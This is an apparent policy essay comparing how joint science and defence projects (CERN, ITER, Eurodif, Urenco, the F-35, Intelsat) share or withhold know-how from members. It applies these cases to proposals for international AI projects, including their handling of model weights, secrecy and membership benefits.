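Ireland became an associate member of CERN in October 2025, for about €1.9 million a year. It did not need to join for the physics, because Irish physicists already worked on CERN's experiments through their universities and could read the results, as anyone can. The government therefore based its case on benefits Ireland did not already have: CERN jobs and training for its citizens, and the chance for its companies to bid for contracts. Some of the jobs would also bring tacit know-how home.

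Spain joined CERN in 1961, left at the end of 1968, mainly because of the cost, and returned in 1983. While it was out, its physicists could read CERN's papers, so Spain could still benefit from the research without paying for the laboratory. But it then had few particle physicists who could take advantage of full membership. When Spain returned, the government also funded a national programme in particle physics, which trained scientists to use the laboratory.

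The return also suited Spain as a new democracy that wanted closer ties with the rest of western Europe, and it joined the European Community less than three years later. This motive is hard to separate from the scientific one, since both gave the government a reason to rejoin at about the same time.

Austria nearly left CERN in 2009. On 7 May its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw because membership cost about €20 million a year, some 70 percent of its budget for membership of international research organisations. Hahn wanted to spend the money on other European projects. Scientists protested, and eleven days later Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled him.

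Austria would have kept access to everything CERN published, so the minister could argue that it would lose little scientific knowledge by leaving. But Austrians would have lost their preference for CERN jobs and contracts, and the government would have lost its vote. Leaving would also have damaged Austria's reputation as a reliable partner, which probably helps explain why the chancellor acted so quickly. The contribution and the benefits hardly changed in eleven days, but the political damage from leaving became much clearer.

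### What happened to Russia's access after 2022

Russia has remained one of ITER's seven members since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the US Department of Energy still describes the members as ITER's joint owners and governors. At CERN, Russia was only an observer, but the Council suspended that status in March 2022. The Council later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024.

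Most of the difference comes from Russia's legal position and how each project divides its work. ITER's treaty lets a member withdraw but has no procedure for expelling one. Russia was also making a large magnet, heating equipment and the stands for testing port plugs, and the other members would have had to replace all of these. Russian institutes contributed to CERN's detectors, but the accelerator did not depend on Russia in the same way.

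Russia therefore kept its existing licences, its rights to ITER's future inventions and its vote. Science|Business pointed out in 2023 that any new formal relationship between Britain and ITER would need Russia's consent. So Russia could stop Britain from becoming a partner in a project based in Europe, even though Russia was under European sanctions.

At CERN, several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their places in the experiments. Some continued by moving to institutes in other countries. The Council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory north of Moscow, a decision some critics thought too lenient.

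Ending the agreement stopped Russian institutes from using CERN's facilities and getting early access to new data. But their scientists keep what they learned from building detectors and analysing collisions, and they can still use everything CERN publishes.

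## What happened in joint projects that kept know-how from their members?

Governments have often accepted secrecy in a joint project when the project gave them something they needed, such as fuel, aircraft or telephone links. They objected most when secrecy left them dependent on another government for their security. ITER and CERN do not generally withhold know-how from their members, so the evidence comes from four other cases: the wartime work on the atomic bomb, two European companies that enrich uranium, the F-35 fighter, and the satellite organisation Intelsat.

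### Britain and the atomic bomb

British scientists did much of the early work on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, at Birmingham University, showed that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had thought. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, had concluded that the project was too large for Britain. He advised Churchill to move the design work and its staff to the United States, according to the British Academy's chronology of British nuclear policy.

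The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) between Roosevelt and Churchill gave different people different rights to information. The members of a joint policy committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their closest technical advisers could learn everything. Scientists could exchange ideas fully, but only with those working on the same part of the problem. On the design and operation of large plants, the United States and Britain would exchange only what the committee thought would help to finish the atomic bomb sooner.

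For everyone below the committee, this was a need-to-know rule. It served the war effort but gave Britain no right to learn how to build the plants that made the explosive material, knowledge it would need for its own programme. Churchill also gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. The first of a team of 19 British scientists reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in December 1943.

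Britain received two further promises. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how Britain and the United States then disagreed about what those words meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to information that would help it now. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that he had never understood it to include the design of plants. American officials also worried that a plutonium reactor in Britain would be exposed in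 a future war.

In August 1946 the US Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, known as the McMahon Act. It forbade sharing information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to help a foreign country, even Britain, faced up to 20 years in prison.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that this cut-off drove Britain to build its own bomb. In August 1945 Attlee told ministers that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. On 18 December 1945 a British cabinet committee authorised a reactor at Windscale to produce plutonium. That was eight months before the Act and only a month after Truman had signed the promise of full cooperation. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly took the formal decision to develop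 weapons.

*What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, gives several reasons for the decision. The Soviet Union looked threatening, NATO was still more than two years away, and Britain could not be sure of American protection. Prestige mattered too. When two economic ministers objected in October 1946 to spending £30–40 million on a plant to enrich uranium, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on having "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

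The cut-off of information probably strengthened the case for a British bomb, and it must have made the work slower and more expensive. But even a generous exchange would not have given Britain control over American weapons.

The Act also could not take back what people had already learned. American officials knew that Britain was the next country most likely to be able to build a bomb, because its scientists had returned from the project. Britain tested one in October 1952. The Soviet Union had already done so in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project with the British team and passed its secrets to Moscow. American secrecy therefore held back Britain, an ally that had been promised cooperation in writing, without stopping the Soviet Union. An opponent of sharing could fairly reply that Fuchs got in because the United States had admitted the British team.

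Britain also had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. This imbalance helped bring the United States back to negotiations in late 1947. Under the resulting agreement, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got exchanges in nine technical areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than Britain would have liked.

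Exchanges about weapons resumed only in 1958. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so it needed less help and had more to offer.

### Eurodif and Iran's lost fuel

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors rely on. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few percent to make power-station fuel, and taking the same process further makes material for bombs. A country that learns to enrich uranium is therefore much closer to a weapon than one that buys the fuel.

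Eurodif, a uranium enrichment venture dating from 1973, had France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran as partners, but only France had access to the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the foreign partners helped finance a plant in France and bought enriched uranium from it, but took no part in running it. Without access to the technology, they lacked information they needed as owners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in a new process, which made their votes less useful to them.

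The European partners seem to have accepted the bargain. They still held shares in 2007, and by the middle of that decade Eurodif was exporting fuel to almost 100 reactors. Their many other ties with France gave them good reason to expect it to deliver.

Iran's experience was very different. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which would have entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The plant began operating that same year. In a French court case, *Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), companies involved in the agreements claimed compensation and tried to seize the loan repayments due to Iran.

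The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver any, arguing that the contract had expired in 1990.

Iran nevertheless remained a shareholder through Sofidif, a company it owned jointly with France. Sofidif held 25 percent of Eurodif and Iran held 40 percent of Sofidif, according to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, so Iran's indirect stake was 10 percent. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that this stake gave Iran no access to technology or right to enriched uranium. France was also blocking Iran's dividends because of United Nations sanctions.

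Iran has used this history to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself, but the argument is weaker than it looks because Iran broke the contract first. Iran also secretly obtained centrifuge designs in 1987, several years before France refused to deliver, so the refusal cannot have started its enrichment programme.

Even so, Eurodif showed a weakness in giving members a product instead of know-how. A supplier can stop deliveries when relations break down, but it cannot take back what another country's engineers have learned. When Russia later offered Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil, Iran hesitated, and Arms Control Today suggests that Eurodif may have been one reason.

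### Urenco and the theft of its designs

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop gas centrifuges together. These are cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium from heavier. All three countries had access to the technology through their joint company, Urenco, and they kept it from everyone else. Eurodif's foreign shareholders, by contrast, owned part of a process but were not allowed to learn how it worked. The Urenco partnership has lasted for more than fifty years.

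Each partner also had to rely on the others' security. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated German documents about an advanced centrifuge, copied designs and collected the names of suppliers. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and helped lead its enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

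Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs Iran obtained from it in 1987 had been stolen from Urenco, and they gave Iran the kind of knowledge that Eurodif had denied it as a shareholder.

Khan could read German designs in the Netherlands only because the partners shared them, so the theft resulted partly from openness within the group. But the Dutch firms also let him see documents and visit a plant without the proper clearance, which sharing between governments did not require. Stricter control of individual employees might have stopped the theft even if the three governments had kept sharing everything with one another.

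The French process lost much of its value as it aged. In 2003 Areva, the state-owned company that ran Eurodif, agreed to buy half of the company that makes Urenco's centrifuges.

### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 is an American fighter that eight other countries helped to pay for. Britain was the most important partner, and its industry does about 15 percent of the production. The partners got aircraft and contracts but not the source code, the human-readable form of the aircraft's software, which a country needs to modify the aircraft or fit a new missile without American help. American companies also need their government's permission to share technical information abroad, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR, unrelated to ITER).

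In March 2006, while the partners were negotiating the agreement for the production phase, British and Australian officials told Congress that they would not sign without guaranteed access to the technology needed to operate and maintain their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Lord Drayson, the British procurement minister, called this "operational sovereignty", which included the ability to modify the aircraft. Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout* reports that Norway and Denmark invited offers from makers of rival fighters.

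Britain's threat to leave was only partly credible. Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme. FlightGlobal reported that in December 2006 the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the ministry to put most of its effort into a "Plan B" if the United States did not give the required assurances by the end of the year. This suggests Britain did not yet have a serious alternative.

Drayson signed the same month and, according to FlightGlobal, told reporters that he had received the necessary assurances. The settlement seems to have promised Britain results more than the technology itself. Flight International had predicted that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, would still need an export licence to transfer technology to Britain, but that an accord between the governments should guarantee the licence's approval.

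The dispute resumed in 2009, when the programme office announced that it would not release the source code. *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011) reports the views of nine people from British companies and seven from the British government and parliament. Some said that Britain had received everything it needed so far. One official doubted that even written assurances would be honoured. A company representative complained that the firm had never been allowed access to the software and would not fully know what the systems were doing when something failed.

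The interviewees also said the rules slowed the work. Requests typically took six to nine months to get through Washington. After a fire at a supplier's factory, one company decided it would be easier to wait for the supplier to rebuild than to get American approval for a new one. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Defence Committee, said he would encourage British industry to design products that avoided the American rules altogether. If enough companies did so, the United States would lose suppliers and influence over what its allies build.

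This evidence is limited because it comes from only 16 interviewees, most of whom would have benefited from looser rules. They often found it hard to separate the effects of export controls from the ordinary difficulties of a complex project. Their ratings were also milder than their anecdotes. Asked on a scale of 1 to 10 whether American requirements had caused major delays, company representatives averaged 6.0 and officials 5.3.

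No partner left the programme over the source code, and Norway and Denmark eventually bought the F-35. They wanted a stealth fighter, and no European company had one to sell. Britain's Ministry of Defence now says it can operate its aircraft when and where it chooses, and rejects claims that the United States could disable them with a "kill switch", according to the UK Defence Journal.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system. Turkish companies made parts for the F-35, but this did not protect Turkey's access to the aircraft, whereas Russia's treaty rights and components have helped it keep its place in ITER.

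### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States founded the satellite network Intelsat with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia. It could have built a network without them. It had a large technological lead, and the American company Comsat had raised $200 million and ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed anything. It worked with them because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached developing countries.

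Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar structure for AI, reports that Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on the capital they invested, the right to own ground stations, and contracts if their companies were competitive. The United States held 60.1 percent of the votes at first and could never fall below 50.5 percent. But on important decisions it needed the agreement of members with another 12.5 percent, which in practice meant some of the Europeans.

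Intelsat members had narrower rights to know-how than Forethought suggests when it lists free access to all inventions and technical data among the benefits. Under the founding treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), contractors normally had to disclose inventions arising from their work for Intelsat. Members could use these inventions without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and the equipment that controlled them. For example, a French company could put a new antenna on an Intelsat satellite for free, but had no such right for a French satellite. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, let members use inventions for other purposes too, on fair and reasonable terms.

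The treaty also excluded everything to do with launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. European governments later developed their own rocket, Ariane, partly because the United States had attached conditions to launching Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite that might have competed with Intelsat.

Intelsat awarded contracts for the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work in proportion to members' shares only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. This kept costs down but offered little to countries without a space industry. At a conference in 1969, India proposed compensating them with technical assistance. Intelsat's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) records that Poland, an observer, supported the proposal and argued that such countries were paying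 twice for the slow development of their industries.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology. They temporarily accepted American control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. By the time of the permanent agreements, their position was stronger. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

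Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, mainly because cables and other satellites had become strong competitors and the United States no longer needed it for the Cold War. Restrictions on know-how seem to have had little to do with that decision. A telephone company could connect its customers' calls without knowing how to build a satellite, and it would notice at once if the service stopped.

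### Comparing the cases

Four selected cases cannot prove a general rule about how members react to secrecy. Three are well known partly because of a quarrel or a theft, while projects whose members accepted secrecy without complaint have left historians less to study. Nobody can know what Britain would have done without the McMahon Act, or whether Iran would have relied on French fuel if France had delivered it. In every project except Urenco, one government dominated, so it is hard to tell whether the other members resented the secrecy or their dependence on that government.

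The cases suggest that a member's need to act alone matters a great deal. Britain wanted a bomb it could use without American permission, but Belgium wanted fuel and could accept buying it from a reliable seller. What a member can offer or threaten also matters. Britain had uranium ore to trade in 1947, while the European governments that joined Intelsat in 1964 had no rival network and had to wait for better terms.

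| Project | What members received | What they did not receive | How they reacted | Other causes at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American atomic work | A place in wartime research and a share of uranium ore | A general right to know-how about large plants; after 1946, most other information | Britain built its own reactors and bomb | Fear of the Soviet Union, prestige, no guarantee of American protection |
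| Eurodif | Enriched uranium and dividends; Iran never received any uranium | The enrichment process | European partners stayed; Iran cancelled, later asked for fuel, and then cited the refusal as a reason to enrich its own | Iran's revolution, unpaid debts, sanctions |
| Urenco | Shared centrifuge technology | Nothing comparable among the three partners | They stayed together, despite Khan's theft | Close political ties; lax security at Dutch firms |
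| F-35 | Aircraft, contracts and assurances about independent use | Source code and some technical information | Several threatened to leave or looked at rivals, but none left over secrecy | Money already spent, work for industry, no comparable European fighter |
| Intelsat | Service, returns on capital, competitive contracts, inventions for Intelsat's own use | Launcher technology; at first, free use of inventions elsewhere | They joined, then negotiated more power; some later built their own systems | American technological lead, Cold War politics, growing competition |

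## What would proposed joint AI projects share with members, and what would they keep secret?

Most proposals for a joint AI project would let members use its models and share its profits, but few would have the project teach members to build such models themselves. The worry behind these proposals is that AI know-how is much easier to misuse than knowledge of fusion or particle physics. The proposals differ on how much secrecy this justifies, and some use CERN's name without adopting its duty to publish.

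### The case for secrecy

A state that obtained every drawing of ITER would still have to spend many years and billions of euros building the machine, and would then have an experiment, not a power station. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model as soon as he has enough computers, without paying to train it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an AI partnership between the United States and its allies, put the cost of a leading training run at $10–100 million, which on past trends would rise to $10–100 billion within a decade.

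In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that thieves could steal a model's weights before it goes on sale, while its developers are still using it internally. She also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

A stolen model can also do harm directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A welding procedure stolen from ITER only helps the thief weld steel, but a thief can use a model that finds software flaws to start attacking computers the same day.

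Stolen training methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because a rival still needs chips and data to apply them. But methods are harder to protect, because an engineer can remember the main ideas behind a model's training and explain them to a new employer, whereas nobody can memorise a large model's weights. A project can protect its weights with guards and secure computers and still let its members know a good deal about the work. To protect its methods, it has to limit what people learn, which leads to need-to-know secrecy.

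The same difficulty arises when a member leaves, because its scientists keep what they have learned, as the British did after Los Alamos. A state that left an AI project could use that knowledge in its next training run if it had the chips, whereas a state that left ITER would need to build a reactor before it could use most of what it knew.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) argues that even research meant to make AI safer can be risky to share. For example, if researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control, outsiders could use the technique to make the largest existing models far more capable.

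Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accepts much of this case but thinks a project could easily take secrecy too far. He argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that weights must stay secret to be secure, but that the project as a whole does not have to. If the project hid its security design, fewer experts could find the flaws in it. Other countries might also see a secretive project as an attempt to race ahead of them, and speed up their own work in response.

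Secrecy is also worth less if rivals already know the methods. Brundage notes that AI companies struggle to keep secrets because so many people move between them. A joint project that recruited the same people would start with few secrets, although it might discover more later.

### Who could join

MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, is the most restrictive of these projects and one of the earliest. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any state could join, perhaps with the United States and China in the lead, and members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations anywhere else. This limit was low even in 2023, since OpenAI had used about 20 times as many calculations to train GPT-4. Although the proposal calls for nearly every state to join the ban, only a few carefully chosen scientists would do the research.

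A more recent proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), takes Intelsat as its model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The draft treaty names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four are important to making advanced chips.

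Other countries and large companies could buy shares in the project. Forethought would invite China to buy shares, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to accept. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

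*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Full members would include EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could pay less to become partial members with less access.

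Brundage would start with a small group of companies and countries, ideally led by the United States, and hopes every country would eventually join. Brundage thinks China's role would need to be decided soon, because China is strong in AI and Taiwan makes so many of the chips.

Other authors disagree more about China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two governments to jointly back the world's best laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* rejects a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great military value and the risk of espionage is high. Its author prefers an alliance modelled on the F-35 programme, in which partners that paid more received more technology, more chances to bid for work and earlier deliveries.

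The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model without members. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments all over the world. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Shares with extra votes might be available only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI.

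Bostrom admits that this would leave poor countries with little influence, but argues that a purely American government project would exclude even more people. He compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for worldwide share ownership is roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else it would be about 0.96. This argument does not apply to a treaty project like Forethought's, which would give poorer countries shares without their having to invest.

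### Who would hold the weights

Under Forethought's proposal, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part that is useless by itself. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle most ordinary questions alone, but it could not decrypt the weights alone. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

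These measures are partly a defence against the United States, the project's largest member, which Forethought worries might build AGI with its partners' help and then seize it. The other founders could block such a move without knowing how the model worked, so the plan gives them a form of control instead of know-how.

Splitting the weights protects them best in storage. A data centre has to use the weights to run the model, so someone who controlled its computers might be able to copy the weights. Chips can keep data hidden while processing it, but when Brundage wrote, experts generally considered this impractical for the largest models. Forethought proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

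Petropoulos and colleagues would make access depend on how dangerous a model is. The laboratory would begin by publishing its models' weights, so that small companies could build on them. Once models became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies, which would help fund its research in return. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run those models itself, and customers would send requests and receive only the answers.

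Full members would have access to models in the upper security tier, but at the last stage this might mean only the right to use them. A member could therefore join a laboratory that published everything and later become only a customer for the best models.

Brundage wants the strongest possible protection for weights before the project tries to make its models much more capable. Nobody should be able to remove them without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Outside scientists could still study the inner workings of the best models, on site or through specially designed remote connections, but could not take a copy. The project might later publish the weights of weaker models or install them in secure data centres around the world.

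### Who would learn how to build the models

MAGIC comes closest to a pure need-to-know project. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, on computers isolated from the internet. They would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and those who revealed secrets could go to prison. After leaving, they could not work on similar AI projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that the project vet its research before sharing it with anyone outside it, even researchers from the states that paid for it.

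They acknowledge that this could slow safety research, because more independent groups would probably try more ideas. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though the network would be harder to secure.

Brundage proposes testing a milder form of compartmentalization. One group might know the latest methods for the first stage of training, another those for improving a model through trial and error, and a third those for running it efficiently. Someone who defected from one group could then reveal only part of what the project knows. The project would take in ideas from all over the world and release only some of them.

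Brundage is unsure that compartments would work, because people who know only their own part of the project may find it hard to assure outsiders that the whole is safe. If compartments made trust impossible, the project might have to share its methods internally and rely on having more chips than its rivals. MAGIC treats compartments as a basic requirement, while Brundage sees them as an experiment that the project could abandon.

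At the European laboratory, openness would be the rule. Petropoulos and colleagues write that hiding information without a clear security reason should be "a red flag that could end programs". Ordinary research would be done at universities and companies in many countries, and scientists would take new techniques back to their home institutions. Research with dangerous uses would be done in a secure central facility, with very little outside collaboration. Petropoulos and colleagues compare this to a building where some partners can enter only the lobby and the most trusted have keys to the vault.

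How much members learned would depend on how much of the work was in the vault, and that amount could change. Under the proposal, the laboratory would decide in advance which advances in AI would trigger stricter rules, such as wider security clearances or moving more work to the central site. The members' representatives would have to approve this plan, so members would at least know what might cause them to lose access. The representatives could also expel a member that passed on technology without permission, but ITER's treaty does not allow such expulsions.

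Under the Forethought plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. The companies' employees would acquire most of the tacit know-how, as suppliers' workers do at ITER. The draft treaty's list of membership benefits does not include teaching members how to train a model.

Investors under Bostrom's proposal would have no special right to know-how either. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose information about its business, and Bostrom counts this as a drawback because competitors could learn from it. The American government can already restrict what foreign investors in defence companies know, so foreign shareholders in an AI company might learn even less than American ones.

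*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) draws on biosafety level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous viruses, for ways to govern a shared AI laboratory and prevent leaks. The comparison fits model weights better than training methods. A virus laboratory can lock up its samples and still publish much of what it learns about them, but an AI laboratory that published its training methods would help others make their own models.

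### What members would own and receive

At ITER, the member or company that makes an invention usually owns it, and the other members receive licences. Under Forethought's proposal, the project itself would own all its inventions and models, and members would receive part of the profits as shareholders. The project could transfer its rights to a private company, but only with a two-thirds majority.

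Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies that paid for a particular research programme own part of the resulting IP. Their laboratory would license some inventions to partners and to new companies founded to sell them. In Bostrom's model, the AI company would own its inventions as any other business does, and might keep some abroad to make it harder for a government to seize them. Brundage leaves open who would own the project's inventions, and the MAGIC paper does not say.

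The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Who could join | Who would hold the weights | Who would learn the methods | Who would own the inventions | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state | The project | Vetted staff, in compartments | Not settled | Scientific breakthroughs, economic gains, greater safety, influence |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | Nine founders; other states and large companies by buying shares | The founders, in encrypted parts | Mainly the companies hired to develop the models | The project | Profits, votes, the right to buy advanced chips |
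| CERN for AI, by Petropoulos and colleagues | European states and trusted partners; others as partial members | Everyone at first; for riskier models, licensed companies or only the laboratory | Many partners for ordinary research; in-house teams for sensitive work | The laboratory, sometimes with companies that fund it | Votes, better access to models, trained scientists, research at home |
| CERN for AI, by Brundage | A US-led group at first, eventually all states | Secure data centres | Staff, perhaps in separate groups | Not settled | Access to AI, a smaller military threat, influence, goodwill |
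| Open global investment, by Bostrom | Anyone who can buy shares | The company | The company's staff | The company | Profits and shareholder votes |

None of the five proposals gives every member a general right to the methods behind the most capable models. The European laboratory comes closest, because scientists from its member countries would do much of the research themselves.

The rewards also differ in how much they favor members over other countries. Forethought would reserve 10 percent of the shares for all countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. Half of these shares would be divided equally between countries and half according to population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 percent of the project's shares from the equal half. The eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15 percent, or almost 2 percent each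 on average, but they would have to pay for their shares.

Countries that stayed out but followed the rules could also buy cheap, restricted access to the models. Only members would get votes, a larger share of the profits and the right to buy the most advanced AI chips. The chips could be especially valuable, because a member could use them to run models or train its own smaller ones. The founders could offer this right because several of them control essential steps in making chips.

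MAGIC's first products would be scientific advances, such as new medicines, which it could share with all its members at almost no extra cost. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the economic benefits and greater safety would be enough to persuade states to join without seeing the research. They offer no evidence that governments would agree. They also say that including more countries may make the project less secure.

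The European plan would give members something closer to what CERN and ITER give theirs. Research and computing centres in several countries would bring jobs and some tacit know-how. But all sensitive research would be done at one site, so most members would host only less sensitive research.

### Could an international project keep its secrets?

One reader of Forethought's report on Intelsat objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop AI technology from spreading. The reader thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea, whatever its other advantages.

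Forethought replied that the project could admit few members, require strong security from both its contractors and its member governments, and share only some kinds of information. For example, each founder might hold an encrypted part of the weights that it couldn't use. Member countries would also have less reason to develop their own advanced models, which they might otherwise release to everyone. Forethought added that some spread of the technology might even be good, because it would prevent a single government or company from becoming too powerful.

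The practical part of this reply is more convincing for weights than for methods, because encryption cannot stop an engineer from explaining an idea. The point about power supports deliberately sharing technology with chosen members. It is a much weaker defence of leaks, because a project cannot choose who steals from it.

Bostrom adds that an international laboratory would have to keep all its employees from passing on code or ideas, even though they would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Fundamental physics does not have this problem. Forethought concedes that adding countries could make a project harder to secure than a purely American one, but thinks government involvement could make it more secure than today's private companies. Both points are plausible, so an international project might well be safer from theft than a company but less safe than a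 national laboratory.

### CERN's name without its rule

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" mostly borrow CERN's method of paying for equipment that no single member could easily afford, whether a particle accelerator or a very large data centre. But CERN must also publish its results, and neither of the two proposals that use CERN's name would apply that requirement to its most capable models.

Petropoulos and colleagues stay closer to CERN's model. They would make openness the default, publish models for as long as it was safe, and have different grades of membership, as CERN does. CERN's grades mainly affect votes, jobs and contracts, but theirs would also determine who could see sensitive research. Brundage also wants a transparent, civilian project that works as a global scientific community, but would consider hiding some of its methods even from its own staff.

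Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for keeping a technology in one place under exclusive control. This is misleading, since CERN's experiments are open to scientists from non-member countries and anyone can read the results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is more careful. It notes that people often call such a project a "CERN for AI", but uses a different name because CERN, ITER and the International Space Station have few military uses.

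No government has adopted any of these plans. The American government launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research by bringing together 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data. The order that created it calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the Hamiltonian Journal reports. But it is a national programme, so it has no member states to share anything with.

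EFAI, the new European laboratory, comes closer to CERN's publication rule than any of the five proposals, because its founders have committed it to open science. But its initial budget is only about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues propose for theirs, so it may be some time before EFAI trains a model that its founders would consider too dangerous to publish.

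## What does a joint AI project give up by choosing secrecy, and can it make up the loss?

A joint AI project that tells its members only what their tasks require gives up know-how as a reason to join. It can make up the loss if its other rewards are large enough or if states have poor alternatives. Nobody knows the real amounts, but invented numbers can illustrate how much those rewards or alternatives would have to change.

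### When a state joins

A household joined the club with the fireworks and the swimming pool if it did better inside than outside. For a state considering a joint AI project, the benefits of membership have five main parts, and the state joins if

use of the models + profit share + votes + contracts and training + know-how − contribution ≥ outside option

Here "votes" means the value of having a say in the project's decisions, and "know-how" means the value of learning to build such models. Suppose the state has to contribute 10, in any unit.

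| | Members-only sharing | Publication to everyone | Secrecy | Secrecy with higher profits and no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the models | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Votes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts and training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Know-how | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total benefits | 13 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Net of the contribution | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Outside option | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
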